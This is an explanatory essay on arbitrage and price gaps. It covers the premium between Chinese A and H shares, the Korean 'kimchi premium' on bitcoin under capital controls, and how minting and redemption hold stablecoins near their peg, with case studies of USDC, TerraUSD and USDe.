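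Huang Lichong, an investment executive, told Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报) that the buyers of the expensive H shares included long-term foreign funds, overseas technology funds, southbound investors and short-term traders. Foreign funds wanted shares in a few Chinese companies that they could compare with global competitors, and these companies had relatively few H shares available to trade.

This explains the demand for the companies, but a foreign fund could have bought CATL's A shares for about a third less. Access rules explain part of the H shares' higher price. CATL's A shares trade on ChiNext and Montage's on the STAR Market, so foreign individuals could not buy either through Stock Connect. Professional funds could buy both, and GigaDevice's A shares are on Shanghai's main board, which is open to everybody. Some funds must hold Hong Kong shares because of their own rules or because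 they follow a Hong Kong index. The small supply of H shares probably also made them hard to borrow, which would have discouraged traders from selling them short and buying A shares.

### Rival explanations of the premium

Investors in the two markets may require different returns. In a standard formula, a share's price is next year's dividend divided by r − g, where r is the return investors require and g is the growth rate of dividends. With a dividend of 5 yuan and growth of 4 percent, investors who require 9 percent will pay 100 yuan and those who require 8 percent will pay 125, so a difference of one percentage point produces a 25 percent premium. Mainland savers may accept lower returns because they have fewer places to put their money, while international funds compare H shares with US bonds. Bi gives rising US real interest rates and a strong dollar as reasons why H shares fell further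 than A shares in October 2026. But Liu and Tang found that the ratio of mainland to Hong Kong interest rates had no clear effect. A general difference in required returns also doesn't explain why CATL's H share is more expensive than its A share.

Speculation can raise a price above what any owner thinks the dividends are worth. Suppose two investors both value a share at 10 yuan today. Tomorrow one will value it at 12 and the other at 8, but neither knows who will be the optimist. If nobody can sell short and the optimist can afford all the shares, tomorrow's price will be 12, whoever the optimist is. Both will therefore pay almost 12 today, because they expect either to value the share at 12 themselves or to sell it to somebody who does. If short selling were easy, the pessimist would sell borrowed shares and push the price back towards 10.

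Mei, Scheinkman and Xiong tested this idea in *Speculative Trading and Stock Prices* (2009) on an earlier pair of Chinese markets. B shares had the same rights as A shares, but until 2001 only foreigners could legally buy them. Between 1993 and 2000, A shares cost on average 420 percent more than the same companies' B shares. A shares changed hands about five times a year, compared with once for B shares, and companies whose A shares traded more heavily tended to have larger premiums. That fits speculation, though buyers also value heavily traded shares because they are easier to sell.

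The modern evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Liu and Tang found that premiums were higher where turnover was higher, by about 6 percentage points for a typical difference in turnover between observations. New listings look more clearly speculative. The nickel company Lygend, whose H shares already traded in Hong Kong, added A shares on 30 September 2026. The A shares roughly tripled on their first day and closed at more than three times the price of the H shares.

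Investors should pay less for a share that is less liquid, meaning harder to sell without moving the price. According to Kashyap, the Shanghai shares in Stock Connect traded approximately $30 billion a day in 2014, and the Hong Kong shares approximately $5 billion. Bi argues that the same amount of selling causes a deeper fall in Hong Kong. Lower liquidity could explain large A-share premiums at small companies whose H shares trade little, but not why buyers paid more for CATL's H shares, of which relatively few were available.

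Scarcity fits CATL better. 证券时报 reports that the broker Huachuang Securities found H shares were more likely to be more expensive than A shares at large companies with high foreign ownership and few tradable H shares. Scarcity works less well as a general explanation. Kashyap notes that nearly all companies with both shares had issued more H shares than A shares, which might have made A shares expensive. But in Liu and Tang's sample, the median company had 2.6 tradable A shares for every tradable H share, and this ratio had no clear effect on the premium.

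Currency expectations have the weakest support. According to Kashyap's summary, Fong, Wong and Yong found in 2008 that expectations of a stronger yuan raised A-share prices without significantly affecting H shares. A stronger yuan should benefit both, since both are claims on the same company's profits. More likely, people hoping to gain on the currency moved money into China and put some of it into shares. The finding predates Stock Connect, which made it easier to move between the two markets.

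The broker CITIC Securities combined several such influences in a model described in 金融界's *中信证券：AH两地上市公司数量或仍将快速提升 AH价差研究愈发重要* (2026). The model predicts each company's premium from its industry, market value, dividends, and the differences in liquidity and volatility between its two shares. In an average month from 2015 to 2022, it explained about 62 percent of the variation in premiums between companies (an R-squared of 0.621). This is the broker's own estimate, for the same years it used to fit the model. The model explains why some companies have larger premiums than others, but leaves the average premium for a separate analysis.

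The model also can't easily separate the explanations. A small company may have a large premium because speculators like it, because its H shares are hard to sell, or both. CITIC uses the model to look for mispricing. If a company's premium is 80 percent and the model predicts 50 percent, the H share looks cheap, and a trader could buy it and sell the A share short. In CITIC's tests on past data, these trades worked best when the difference exceeded 25 percentage points and the company was not among the largest fifth. These companies' A shares are probably also the hardest to borrow, so real traders might not have earned the same profits.

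### Do the two prices move together?

Two prices can be tightly linked despite a large gap between them if the gap always returns to the same size. Peng, Miao and Chow found something like this in 2008, according to Kashyap's summary. The gap between A and H prices tended towards some lasting level other than zero and did not grow without limit.

In Liu and Tang's model, when a company's price gap departs from its normal level for that year, about 69 percent of the departure remains after a month, which gives a half-life of about 1.9 months. If news raised a company's premium from its normal 46 percent to 66 percent, the premium would be back at about 56 percent after two months and about 48 percent after six. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that includes half-lives from under one month to about 17 months. It also doesn't measure pass-through, because a gap can shrink when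 the A share falls as well as when the H share rises.

The premium's normal level has also changed a lot over longer periods. Going by the index, H shares gained about 39 percent relative to A shares between February 2024 and February 2026, although some of that came from companies added to the index. A shares then gained about 18 percent relative to H shares by late October. Both markets fell in October, Hong Kong more sharply, and the premium shrank again in the rebound that followed. The two prices moved in the same direction by different amounts, as they would if both groups of investors were reacting to much of the same news.

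## Bitcoin in South Korea

Someone who buys bitcoin on an American exchange can send it over the internet to a Korean exchange and sell it there, whereas a share bought in Hong Kong has to be sold in Hong Kong. Korean buyers treat the transferred bitcoin like any other. Yet bitcoin has often cost more in South Korea than elsewhere, a gap that traders call the kimchi premium. In January 2018, it briefly cost about 50% more.

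Choi, Lehar and Stauffer (2019), in *Bitcoin Microstructure and the Kimchi Premium*, measured the gap every day from January 2016 to February 2018. They took the average price in won on the Korean exchange Korbit, converted it to dollars, and compared it with the average price on Bitstamp, an exchange that trades in dollars:

premium = (price in won × dollars per won) / price in dollars − 1

The premium averaged 4.73 percent and peaked at 54.48 percent. It was below its average on most days. In another of their samples, which starts a year earlier, the median was 1.39 percent, less than half the mean of 2.97 percent.

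### The trade and its last step

Suppose bitcoin costs $10,000 abroad and the equivalent of $11,000 in Korea. To collect the difference, a trader has to:

1. Buy one bitcoin for $10,000 on a foreign exchange.
2. Send it to an account at a Korean exchange.
3. Sell it there for won worth $11,000.
4. Change the won into dollars and send them abroad, ready for the next purchase.

Step 2 is slow. The bitcoin network adds a block of transactions to its public record about every ten minutes. Many exchanges wait for several blocks before they credit a deposit, and exchanges also add other delays. On 26 December 2017, when the premium was about 28 percent, the newspaper Chosun Ilbo tried sending bitcoin from the American exchange Coinbase to Bithumb in Seoul, and the transfer took nine hours. The price can move a lot in that time, and traders usually couldn't lock in the higher Korean price by selling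 bitcoin short there.

The law limited step 4, but not how much bitcoin a trader could send or sell. Under rules from July 2017, an individual could send abroad at most $3,000 per transfer, $20,000 a year through any one institution, and $50,000 a year in total. In the example, selling about four and a half bitcoins brings in $50,000, so a trader who used the whole allowance would make roughly $4,500 a year before costs. Taking out $1 billion in a year would require the full allowances of 20,000 people. Koreans who start with won face the same limit at the beginning, because they have to send money abroad to buy their first bitcoin.

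Foreigners also needed a Korean bank account and a Korean phone number to open an account at a Korean exchange, and both were very hard for short-term visitors to get. Choi and colleagues found people on internet forums looking for Korean partners, including one who suggested meeting at an airport. Korean lawyers also disagreed that step 2 was clearly legal, since the authorities might later decide that sending bitcoin counted as moving capital.

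Some traders avoided the banks and accepted a worse exchange rate. In April 2021, according to KED Global's *Crypto arbitrage*, bitcoin cost 77.86 million won on the Korean exchange Upbit and 67.92 million won on Binance, the largest foreign exchange, a premium of 14.6 percent. A private money changer in Bucheon, near Seoul, gave 5,450 yuan for a million won, 5.8 percent less than the 5,787 yuan a bank gave. A trader who changed all the proceeds there would have lost 4.5 million won of the 9.9 million won profit on each bitcoin, compared with changing them at the bank's rate. The remaining 5.4 million won, 8 percent of the outlay, had to cover fees, the risk of a fall in the price and any trouble with the authorities.

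### Slow transfers, strong demand and capital controls

Bitcoin takes just as long to reach an exchange in Europe, but money moves freely between the euro area and the United States. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with bitcoin prices in euros. The euro prices were on average 0.27 percent above the dollar price and never differed from it by more than 4.4 percent.

The same obstacles mattered much less in Europe. When the average fee for a bitcoin transfer rose by $1, the Korean premium was typically 0.69 percentage points higher, while the European gap was 0.03 points wider. For each extra minute the network took to confirm a transfer, the difference was 0.27 points in Korea and 0.01 in Europe. Volatility, the size of bitcoin's short-term price swings, had an effect about 16 times as large in Korea as in Europe. When the model included all these factors together, the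 effect of volatility was about eight times as large in Korea, and waiting time no longer had a clear effect of its own in either place. Choi and colleagues conclude that capital controls amplify the ordinary difficulties of trading bitcoin, because the controls leave fewer traders able to respond to a price gap.

The cost of the fee alone can't explain its effect. The fee doesn't depend on the value sent, so an extra dollar is only 0.01 percent of a $10,000 transfer, far less than 0.69. Fees rise when many people want to use the network, and many high-fee days fell in the boom around the start of 2018, when Koreans were also keen to buy, so the estimates can't cleanly separate the effect of slow transfers from that of strong demand.

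Trading volume raises a similar problem. Mei, Scheinkman and Xiong had taken heavy trading in expensive Chinese shares as a sign of speculation. In Korea, too, the premium was higher on days with more bitcoin trading, but the relationship reversed once Choi and colleagues controlled for volatility and fees. They argue that more trading narrowed the gap by making bitcoin easier to sell in Korea, which would not be expected in a speculative bubble. But speculation makes prices volatile, so controlling for volatility may remove some of the speculation they were testing for.

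They then compared 22 markets and found that bitcoin tended to cost more where people had less financial freedom. The median premium was 20.45 percent in Nigeria, where the government had devalued the currency in 2016, and 9.46 percent in Argentina. But the pattern is loose. New Zealand and Sweden have open economies, yet their median premiums were 6.75 and 5.38 percent, both well above Korea's. Thin trading on small local exchanges may explain their premiums.

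*Trading and arbitrage in cryptocurrency markets* (Makarov and Schoar, 2020) covers a larger set of exchanges, 34 in 19 countries. Average price gaps between exchanges in the same country were typically no more than 1 percent. Gaps between countries were far larger and sometimes lasted for weeks. In the winter of 2017–18, bitcoin cost about 40 percent more in Korea than in the United States for several days.

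The gaps widened when bitcoin was rising quickly, and they opened and closed in many countries at the same time. Makarov and Schoar suggest that people with poor banks or tight capital controls have more to gain from bitcoin, so good news about it raises the price they will pay by more than it does for Americans. The controls would also keep arbitrage from closing the gaps. In support, they found that gaps moved together more closely in pairs of countries that both restricted capital flows.

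### Why other coins carried the same premium

A trader stuck with won at a Korean exchange could try to move the money abroad by buying another cryptocurrency. No bank needs to approve a purchase of ether, the second-largest coin, and the trader can send ether abroad as easily as bitcoin.

The trader in the example holds Korean won worth $11,000. If ether also costs 10 percent more in Korea, those won buy ether that sells for $10,000 abroad, so the trader ends up with the original amount, minus fees. If ether's premium were only 4 percent, the same won would buy ether worth $10,577 abroad, a profit of $577 without using a bank. But traders who saw this would sell bitcoin in Korea and buy ether there until the two premiums were equal. Choi and colleagues found nearly identical premiums on bitcoin, ether, litecoin and ripple at Korean exchanges. Makarov and Schoar found that gaps in the price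 of one coin in terms of another were about a tenth as large as gaps in ordinary-money prices on the same exchanges.

The kimchi premium can be thought of as a discount on won. At a 10 percent premium, $11,000 worth of won at a Korean exchange is worth $10,000 to someone who can get it out of the country only as coins. The won still buy Korean goods at ordinary prices, and a trader could in principle export those goods, but would have to arrange shipping and find customers.

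This also applies to the GPU example if the operator refuses to turn credits back into dollars. The trader with 230 credits could buy something else inside, such as a dataset, and sell it outside. As more traders did this, they would bid up the price of everything easy to take out until all of it carried the same markup. A GPU hour would then cost the same number of datasets inside as outside, but the general level of credit prices could drift away from dollar prices.

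### How much profit traders could have collected

Makarov and Schoar estimate that between December 2017 and February 2018, traders left at least $2 billion of potential arbitrage profits uncollected. Transaction costs were far too small to explain this. The risk of hackers or dishonest owners emptying an exchange could have kept some traders away, but it doesn't explain why bitcoin was more expensive in Korea rather than cheaper. Industry reports suggested that large institutions could get around the limits on money transfers. Makarov and Schoar therefore think that too little capital was available to trade against price gaps this large, the shortage that Shleifer and Vishny's model describes.

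Much of the profit that appears in such price data was never available. *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* (Borri, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple strategy on prices from 165 exchanges and 49 currencies between 2014 and 2025. Each week, a hypothetical trader buys bitcoin with dollars on the exchange Kraken and sells it a week later in another market. Selling in the most expensive markets earned about 68 percentage points a week more than selling in the cheapest. A return of 68 percent a week would turn $1 into more than $500 billion in a year, so nobody could have earned it.

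Borri and colleagues then kept only markets that an investor could realistically use, 226 currency pairs and trading venues in 11 currencies, and the return fell to about 3.8 percent a week. Compounded over a year, that would still multiply a trader's money almost sevenfold. They see the return as compensation for risk, because where bitcoin is expensive, it also tends to fall further when the whole market does badly.

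The won is not one of the 11 currencies, so their result gives little information about the size of the Korean gap. It shows only that they would not count on being able to collect it. The result is also compatible with the $2 billion estimate, which is better read as a sign of the barrier's strength than as money that careless traders overlooked.

Price gaps in this market tend to close sooner than those between twin shares. Across all 49 currencies, Borri and colleagues estimate the half-life of a gap at about 1.1 weeks, with no sign that it has shortened since 2020.

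### Cheaper in Korea

In 2026 the gap reversed. Edaily's *한국서 비트코인 250만원 더 싸다…코스피에 밀린 코인 '역김치 프리미엄’* (2026) reports that on 5 June bitcoin cost about 2.5 million won less on Korean exchanges than abroad. Bitcoin was trading below $80,000 at the time, so the discount, which Koreans call a reverse kimchi premium, was roughly 2 to 3 percent.

Edaily blamed a booming stock market and uncertainty about regulation, which had put Koreans off cryptocurrency sooner than investors elsewhere. For *Koreans lose interest in crypto trading*, Lee (2026) interviewed an office worker who had planned to buy heavily in the next slump. When it came, she hesitated because semiconductor companies were doing well and, unlike bitcoin, had real earnings.

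Edaily's *한국이 더 싸다" 비트코인 '역김프' 장기화…왜?* (2026) reported that the discount was still there on 11 August, more than two months later. It had become the longest on record. It ended later that month, while the price of bitcoin was rising sharply. Jun's *Global crypto rally sends trading volumes soaring at Korean exchanges* (2026) reports that bitcoin gained about 22 percent in a week and that daily trading on Upbit, which had been between 300 and 600 billion won, reached 4.61 trillion won on 22 August. The timing fits Makarov and Schoar's finding that Korean prices rise more than prices elsewhere when bitcoin rises.

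A stronger won also helped to end the discount, according to Edaily's *환율 내리고, 투심 살아나니…'최장' 코인 역김치 프리미엄 해소* (2026). The premium depends on the exchange rate because it compares the Korean price with the foreign price converted to won. Suppose bitcoin costs $70,000 abroad and 98 million won in Korea. At 1,430 won to the dollar, the foreign price is 100.1 million won, so Korea has a discount of 2.1 percent. If the won strengthens to 1,380, the foreign price falls to 96.6 million won, and the same Korean price is now a premium of 1.4 percent. In tightly linked markets, the Korean price would have fallen along with the exchange rate. The premium can therefore change when the exchange rate moves, even if Korean demand for bitcoin stays the same.

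Capital controls explain the long discount less well than they explain the premium. To profit from a discount, a trader buys bitcoin in Korea, sells it abroad and brings the dollars back to Korea, and Choi and colleagues note that moving money into Korea is easier than moving it out. That should keep discounts small, and this one was small compared with the premiums of 2018 and 2021. Makarov and Schoar found that outside the United States and Europe, bitcoin almost never traded below the American price. Still, traders who could repeatedly make 2 percent would normally close the gap before the summer ended. Fees and price risk reduce the profit, and few outsiders could take part. The Korea Times reported in August 2026 that 560,000 foreign nationals had Korean crypto accounts but only 90 were active. These obstacles may explain a gap of this size, but nobody seems to have shown that they do.

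### Fast bots and a slow exit

The gap persists even though arbitrage traders act quickly. 方 (2026), in *機器人交易改變南韓比特幣市場生態 「泡菜溢價」判讀難度增*, describes a June 2026 study of 16,228 arbitrage trades between Binance and Bithumb. Traders completed 96 percent of them within five minutes, which strongly suggests they used trading bots.

Five minutes is less than the average wait for a bitcoin block, so the traders probably did not wait for a bitcoin transfer in most of these trades. They may have used a coin with a faster network. Or they may have kept money and coins ready in both markets, which removes both the wait and the price risk of step 2.

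Suppose a trader starts with ten bitcoins at a Korean exchange and $100,000 at a foreign one. Prices are $11,000 and $10,000 as before. When the bot sees the gap, it sells one bitcoin in Korea and buys one abroad at almost the same moment. The trader still owns ten bitcoins and has gained $1,000. After ten such trades, which might take a few minutes, the position looks like this:

| | In Korea | Abroad |
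|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 bitcoins | $100,000 |
| After ten trades | won worth $110,000 | 10 bitcoins |

The trader can send the ten bitcoins back to Korea within hours. Replacing the $100,000 is harder, because the money is now in won. In 2017, an individual could take only $50,000 a year out of Korea, less than half of the proceeds. The trader could sell the bitcoins abroad for dollars, but would then have none to sell in Korea. Buying coins with the won would mean paying the premium. However fast the bot is, it cannot continue the arbitrage until more won can leave Korea.

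The size of the premium therefore depends on how much money can leave Korea compared with how much bitcoin Koreans want to buy. If they want to buy $100 million more a day than other Koreans will sell them, and arbitrageurs can get only $20 million a day out of the country, the price in Korea has to rise until some buyers give up and some owners decide to sell. When the premium returned, Rachael Lucas, an analyst at the exchange BTC Markets, said in 金融界's *比特币上涨重振 韩国散户情绪“泡菜溢价”重现* (2026) that capital controls make Korean buying appear as a price gap instead of a flow of arbitrage money.

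方 instead concludes that a wide premium may now reflect the bots' quick reactions more than enthusiasm among Korean investors. That seems unlikely, because bots that buy abroad and sell in Korea narrow the premium. If it stays wide, demand in Korea must be greater than they can supply.

Bots leave very little arbitrage profit within a single exchange, where no won or dollars have to cross a border. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues, 2026) identified 402 million likely cases on Binance, over about five years, in which someone swapped one coin for another through a third because that route was slightly cheaper. The two halves of each swap were at most 10 milliseconds apart, and the average profit after fees was under a dollar.

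The operator of a sandbox could limit how many credits can be cashed out, just as Korea limits how much money each person can send abroad. Such a limit would hold back even very fast agents. But if it applied to each account rather than each person, it would work only if nobody could easily open thousands of accounts.

### The rules since 3 December 2026

On 3 December 2026, South Korea brought cross-border cryptocurrency transfers under its foreign-exchange law. According to the Korea Herald's *Gov't tightens oversight of cross-border crypto transfers under new FX rules* (2026), a company that handles such transfers must register with the finance ministry, and needs suitable systems and qualified staff to do so. By 3 December, 26 companies had registered. Registered companies must report the details of each transfer to the Bank of Korea, which shares them with other agencies, including the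 tax and customs authorities.

These rules require registration and reporting, and The Korea Herald mentions no cap on how much anyone may transfer. Bitcoin can still cross the border freely, but the authorities can now see who sends it. The revised rules also tighten controls on money changers, who provide one route for getting won out of the country. To register, a money changer needs at least 10 million won ($7,530) of its own capital, and the government will revoke its registration after a single violation involving illicit remittances.

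Reporting could either shrink or widen the premium. Some Koreans buy coins at home and sell them abroad to get around the limits on sending money out, and their purchases raise the Korean price. If reporting deters them, the premium should shrink. Arbitrageurs bring coins into Korea and sell them, which lowers the price. If reporting deters those who relied on irregular ways of taking their won out, fewer coins will reach Korean buyers and the premium should grow.

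## Stablecoins: how minting and redeeming hold a price

A stablecoin is a blockchain token with a promised price, unlike the bitcoin traded in Korea. Its issuer tries to keep it at a fixed value, usually one dollar, in most cases by holding dollar assets in reserve and exchanging tokens for dollars on request. Dollar stablecoins were worth about $308 billion in mid-2026, according to *Stablecoins and (Non)Crypto Shocks* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC made up more than 80 percent of that.

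Most holders never deal with the issuer. They trade existing tokens on exchanges, where supply and demand often move the price slightly above or below a dollar. A smaller group of approved customers can also trade with the issuer, which creates ("mints") tokens for a dollar each and takes them back ("redeems" them) at the same price. These customers hold the exchange price near a dollar by trading in both places.

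### The two trades

Suppose USDT costs $0.995 on an exchange. An approved trader can:

1. Buy 1 million tokens for $995,000.
2. Send them to Tether, which takes them out of circulation.
3. Receive $1,000,000 by bank transfer, minus a fee of $1,000.

The trader keeps $4,000. If USDT costs $1.005, the trader does the reverse, paying Tether $1,000,000 plus a $1,000 fee for a million new tokens and selling them for $1,005,000. That also earns $4,000. Redeeming shrinks the supply of tokens when they are too cheap, and minting adds to it when they are too expensive.

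Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj (2023), in *What keeps stablecoins stable?*, report that Tether charged 0.1 percent to mint or redeem tokens, with a minimum fee of $1,000 for redemptions. Tether's smallest allowed transaction was $100,000. A trader who bought 100,000 tokens at $0.995 and redeemed them would lose $500 because of the minimum fee. Redeeming 100,000 tokens was profitable only if the price was below $0.99, while redeeming a million was profitable below $0.999. Minting 100,000 tokens and selling them at $1.005 would earn $400. For small traders, the no-trade band was therefore much wider below a dollar than above it.

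Delays also limit the trade. If the bank transfer in step 3 takes one working day, a trader with $995,000 can redeem about five times a week, however fast its software is. In the minting trade, the wait comes before the sale, so the premium may disappear before the tokens arrive, unless the trader already owns tokens to sell.

Nobody was obliged to swap Shell shares for Royal Dutch shares, but Tether promises to redeem USDT for $1, so a trader who buys it at $0.995 profits if Tether pays. The promise fixes what the trader will receive and roughly when, so the main risk is that the issuer pays late, pays in something else or doesn't pay. However, minting and redeeming each limit the price in only one direction. *A Classification Framework for Stablecoin Designs* (2019) points out that if holders can redeem tokens but not mint them, the price has a floor but no ceiling.

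### What wider access did for Tether

For years, one customer, the exchange Bitfinex, handled most of this trade. Bitfinex has the same parent company as Tether and originally had a monopoly on distributing new USDT. From late 2018, other investors could also deal directly with Tether. In April 2019, Tether began moving from the Omni blockchain, which adds a block about every ten minutes, to Ethereum, which then added one about every 15 seconds. An average of 1.4 addresses a day traded with Tether on Omni, compared with 4.0 on Ethereum.

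Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj compared USDT's price before and after the move:

| | April 2017 to April 2019 | April 2019 to March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from $1 | −0.28% | −0.01% |
| Lowest price | $0.950 | $0.970 |
| Highest price | $1.030 | $1.012 |
| Half-life of a gap | 6.5 days | 3.3 days |

The half-lives mean about 10 percent of a gap closed each day before the move and about 19 percent afterwards. The typical gap, in either direction, shrank by about half. Other stablecoins might have become steadier in the same period, so Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj also compared USDT with two that had not changed blockchain, Paxos and TrueUSD. USDT's gaps shrank by 0.24 to 0.29 percentage points relative to theirs.

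The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. USDT improved relative to the other two coins in the third quarter of 2019, not in April. Tether moved its tokens gradually, which could explain the lag. But Bitfinex raised $1 billion in May 2019, which may have reassured people that Tether could pay. Using a separate method, Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj attribute up to half of the improvement to wider access.

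Their evidence is also stronger for minting than for redeeming. Around 85 percent of mintings took place when USDT cost more than a dollar. The average profit margin on minting, after costs, was 0.47 percent on Omni and 0.13 percent on Ethereum, and the lower margin on Ethereum is consistent with more traders competing there. Redemptions lost money on average on both blockchains. Many redeemers probably just wanted dollars or were moving tokens between blockchains.

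### Few redeemers, and the risk of a run

Even after these reforms, very few traders redeemed USDT. Ma, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *Stablecoin Runs and the Centralization of Arbitrage*, counted them on the Ethereum blockchain, in data that run to early 2022:

| | USDT | USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Traders redeeming in an average month | 6 | 521 |
| Largest trader's share of redemptions | 66% | 45% |
| Median discount when below $1 | 0.11% | under 0.01% |
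| Average discount when below $1 | 0.54% | 0.01% |
| Extra price gap when traders mint or redeem another 10% of all tokens in a day | 2.1 cents | 1.6 cents |

One firm can use several addresses, so the number of firms may be even smaller. Circle let ordinary businesses register, while Tether put applicants through lengthy checks and restricted where they could be based.

Across the six coins that Ma and colleagues studied, those with fewer redeemers tended to have larger price gaps. USDC had almost 90 times as many redeemers as USDT, but the two coins' figures in the last row of the table differ by only about a third. A few large firms can apparently close most of the price gap that hundreds of smaller ones would. USDT's discounts may also partly reflect doubts about its reserves, which were riskier than USDC's.

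Tether could presumably have steadied its price by approving more traders. Ma and colleagues argue that an issuer may have a good reason not to, because easier redemption makes a run more likely. In their model, while the issuer can still pay, a holder who sells on an exchange receives:

price = 1 − K × share of holders selling

K is small when there are many redeemers with plenty of money. Suppose there are 100 tokens backed by $100 of reserves, and holders sell half of the tokens. If the issuer can raise only 90 cents per dollar of reserves by selling them quickly, it has to sell $55.56 of reserves to pay out $50. That leaves $44.44 for the other 50 tokens, or 88.9 cents each.

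If K is 0.05, those who sell get 97.5 cents, more than the 88.9 cents from waiting, so everyone else should sell too, and a run begins. If K is 0.30, sellers get only 85 cents, so the rest do better by waiting. The full model also includes what holders can earn by lending their tokens and the chance that the reserves turn out to be worthless, but neither changes the direction of the result.

The danger in this example comes from the 10 cents lost in a hurried sale. If the issuer could sell its reserves at full value, the remaining holders would still have a dollar each and no reason to run. Ma and colleagues therefore want regulators to set rules on redemption and reserves together. Redemption fees can also discourage runs, but they make the price less stable. Chicago Booth's *How to Make Cryptocurrencies More Stable*, which covers an earlier version of the research, reports that even moderate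 fees could reduce the risk considerably.

The model also assumes that holders understand why the price has fallen. If they took a discount as a sign of bad reserves, restricting redemption could cause the panic it was meant to prevent. Ma and colleagues reply that issuers with riskier reserves would then want more redeemers, but Tether had fewer. This evidence is weak because it assumes that Tether chose well.

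### USDC: redemption stops for a weekend

On Friday 10 March 2023, regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank. That night Circle announced that $3.3 billion of USDC's reserves, about 8 percent, was stuck there. Circle could pay out dollars only when banks were open, so redemptions almost stopped until Monday. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Du, Sonawane and Watsky (2025), reports that USDC fell as low as 86 cents.

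Traders could still buy cheap tokens, but they couldn't redeem them. Even if Circle had lost the whole $3.3 billion, the remaining reserves would have covered about 92 cents per token. The price fell below that, so holders either feared other losses or couldn't find enough buyers willing to wait. A buyer at 86 cents who redeemed on Monday made 16 percent, but on Saturday nobody knew whether the government would protect the bank's depositors.

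On Sunday evening it announced that it would. USDC rose sharply at once, while redemption was still closed, and returned to a dollar when Circle resumed redemptions on Monday. Much of the recovery therefore came from news about the reserves, not from arbitrage. Du and colleagues note that suspending redemption cannot stop a run the way closing a bank can, because holders can keep selling to each other. On Saturday, holders traded nearly $2 billion of USDC in a single hour.

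USDC's fall spread to Dai through another fixed-rate promise. Dai is a stablecoin backed mainly by loans against other cryptocurrencies, and its issuer, MakerDAO, had set up a program that exchanged Dai and USDC one for one. Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj had found that this program steadied Dai's price. But when USDC was worth 90 cents and Dai was worth more, traders could swap USDC for Dai and sell the Dai at a profit. They did so until Dai had fallen as far as USDC.

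The program accepted at most 950 million USDC a day. When traders reached the limit on Saturday, USDC fell further than Dai, and when the program reopened, the two prices converged again. Similar programs spread the losses to two smaller coins, USDP and GUSD, which fell to about 91 and 96 cents although neither had money at Silicon Valley Bank. MakerDAO's members voted within about two hours to cut the limit and raise the fee, but their rules delayed the change by 48 hours, and the worst was over by then.

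Problems with USDC could also have spread to the rest of the financial system. Circle's cash at US financial institutions fell from $11.5 billion on 6 March to $3.7 billion on 31 March. If the run had continued, Circle might have had to sell US government debt during a banking crisis.

### TerraUSD: redemption pays in a collapsing token

TerraUSD, or UST, had no dollar reserves. Instead, anyone could redeem one UST at any time for a dollar's worth of LUNA, another token from the same company. The software looked up LUNA's price, destroyed the UST and created new LUNA. A million UST became 20,000 LUNA when LUNA's price was $50, and 10 million LUNA when it was 10 cents.

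With UST at 90 cents, a trader could buy a million UST for $900,000 and swap them for LUNA nominally worth $1 million. The trader still had to sell the LUNA, and lost money if its price fell by more than 10 percent first. Each trade increased the supply of LUNA and the number of people selling it. Liu, Makarov and Schoar found in *Anatomy of a Run* that swap fees and the risk that exchanges would be slow to clear LUNA for trading also discouraged people from making the trade. Alameda Research, a trading firm with privileged access to the exchange FTX, used the swap more than any other depositor at Anchor, the system's lending program.

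Many people held UST because Anchor paid 19.5 percent interest, most of it a subsidy. On 7 May 2022, two large depositors withdrew 375 million UST, and others followed. By late on 9 May, the total value of LUNA was no more than that of UST, and UST fell to 75 cents. On 12 May, according to Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj, LUNA was worth only about a tenth as much as the outstanding UST. Holders swapped $4.65 billion of UST for LUNA in the week to 13 May, by which time UST was below 20 cents. The company's bitcoin reserve, worth $1.8 billion at its peak, had covered about a tenth of the UST in circulation and was soon gone.

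So the trade failed at its final step, when the trader sells the LUNA received for redeeming UST. Liu and colleagues note that creating new LUNA need not lower its price if investors already treat UST as a debt that LUNA must cover. But this holds only if LUNA is worth enough to cover the debt.

UST had also lost its peg a year earlier, in May 2021, and recovered. Liu and colleagues show that the company behind UST made almost all the swaps itself and presumably kept the LUNA. According to a lawsuit by the US securities regulator, a third party also bought UST to support the price. Traders seem to have taken the recovery as proof that the mechanism worked, but a price that returns to its peg is not necessarily evidence of arbitrage.

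### USDe: one exchange loses its link

USDe is a synthetic stablecoin issued by Ethena. In the standard arrangement, Ethena holds ether and an equally large bet against ether in the futures market. If ether falls by 10 percent, $100 of it loses $10 and the bet gains $10, so the total stays near $100.

On 10 October 2025, a threat of new American tariffs on China set off a crash in cryptocurrencies. USDe briefly fell to 65 cents on Binance, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026). CryptoSlate's *$2B stablecoin depeg exposes cracks in crypto’s ‘synthetic dollar’ system* quotes an investor who said it fell to 95 cents on the exchange Bybit and by only 0.3 percent on Curve, a trading platform that runs on a blockchain. Ethena, which issues USDe, kept redeeming it throughout and processed $2 billion in redemptions in 24 hours.

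Anyone who could buy USDe on Binance at 65 cents and redeem it with Ethena would have made 35 cents per token, but traders couldn't get tokens from Binance to a place where they were worth a dollar. Ethena's founder, Guy Young, said that problems at Binance had kept market makers from completing this trade, cryptonewz reported in 2025. He had an interest in blaming Binance, but USDe fell much less elsewhere, which supports his account, and Binance acknowledged "technical issues", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

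Binance's own rules made the fall worse. Customers could use USDe as collateral for loans, and Binance valued it at its price on Binance's own market. Someone who had borrowed $80,000 against 100,000 USDe now had collateral worth $65,000, so the exchange sold it, which pushed the price down further. Binance compensated customers for losses during about 40 minutes, though the price stayed low for a few hours, according to Liberty Street Economics. Binance paid about $283 million and then promised another $300 million. It also decided to include redemption prices when valuing such tokens, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025).

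Whether USDe deepened the wider crash is less clear. The New York Fed economists argue that redemptions forced Ethena to close its futures bets and sell ether. Young says Ethena met the redemptions without closing any of those bets. According to Binance's records, the market hit its lowest point between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, about a quarter of an hour before USDe's severe fall, so that fall did not start the crash.

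### Redemption rules in 2026

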